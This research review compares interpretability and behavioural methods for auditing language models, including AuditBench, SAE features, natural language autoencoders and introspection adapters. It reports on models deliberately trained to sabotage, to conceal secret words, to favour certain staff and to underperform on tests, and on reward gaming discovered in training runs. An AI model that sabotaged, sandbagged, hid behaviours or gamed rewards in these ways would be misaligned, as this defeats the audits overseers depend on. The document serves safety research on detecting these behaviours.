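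AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent is told so. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither of them and identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic. The result is reassuring, but the test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

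Researchers have also found faults that nobody planted. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied SAE features and language-model summaries to large training runs in which models played the board game Diplomacy. The analysis revealed bugs in the game environment, unexpected switches of language and a new way of gaming the reward. This result and the malformed translations behind Claude's replies in Russian show that the approach can work on natural faults. But the Diplomacy study doesn't show how many faults the analysis missed. Researchers plant faults so that they can measure this.

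### What a model doesn't say

Another argument for descriptions is that they may reveal things that never appear in a model's answers. Kempf and colleagues give an example of such a fault. They used a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, and neither of their methods noticed. When they looked into it, they found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to the test prompts. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. (Their SAE couldn't do this because it read only the answers.)

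The NLA audit is the best support for this argument, because agents without training data rarely found the motive by other means. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports more evidence, from four models fine-tuned to conceal the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". NLAs trained on the original models produced text containing the secret word at 14–27% of positions. Because the fine-tuned models never write the word, the NLAs can't have produced it only by reconstructing the text the model was reading, which is a common objection to such tools. But these models do give hints, and a verbalizer that picked up a hint about something bright in the night sky could guess "moon" without finding the word itself in the activations.

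An unusual format can also bring out behaviour that a model hides in conversation. None of the white-box tools helped agents discover that one AuditBench model favoured Anthropic's staff. With assisted user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they were Anthropic employees, and agents identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator should therefore try several ways of getting a model to produce text before concluding that only descriptions could reveal a behaviour.

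Some faults are hard to find with either approach. Shenoy and colleagues describe a contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute with models trained to underperform deliberately on tests. None of ten methods, including prompting and probes of the models' internals, reliably identified these models. The introspection adapter's responses described deliberate underperformance 33% of the time for these models, compared with 16% for AuditBench models that don't do this. The higher rate is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't establish that a particular model is underperforming deliberately.

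### Descriptions as a source of hypotheses

A more modest defence, with better evidence behind it, is that descriptions only need to suggest what to test. The question-mark feature led DeepMind's team to compare the wording of their two datasets, and the features about governance led AuditBench's agents to ask about AI policy. In both cases an easy check settled the question, so it was not a serious problem if some descriptions were wrong.

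Simpler methods suggested the same kinds of hypothesis in most of the comparisons, though, and often did so more reliably. They also don't require training an SAE. It makes sense to start with varied prompts and a search of all the training data, then turn to descriptions if these fail or the training data isn't available.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and more of it to removing a known problem when nobody has data that separates the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. The classifier for professors and nurses is an example. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which means the task is easier than it had seemed and lowers confidence that the method would succeed on harder ones.

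Deleting words works there because much of the evidence of gender is in words such as "she" and "husband". In a harder example from Marks, a model that tells people what they already believe and one that tells them what it represents as true could give the same answers throughout training, and no list of words would separate the two. A commenter doubted that such problems would arise often in practice, since people could put the effort of interpreting the model into creating the missing data instead. One could test this by having two groups work on the same model for the same number of hours, one reading features and the other writing new examples.
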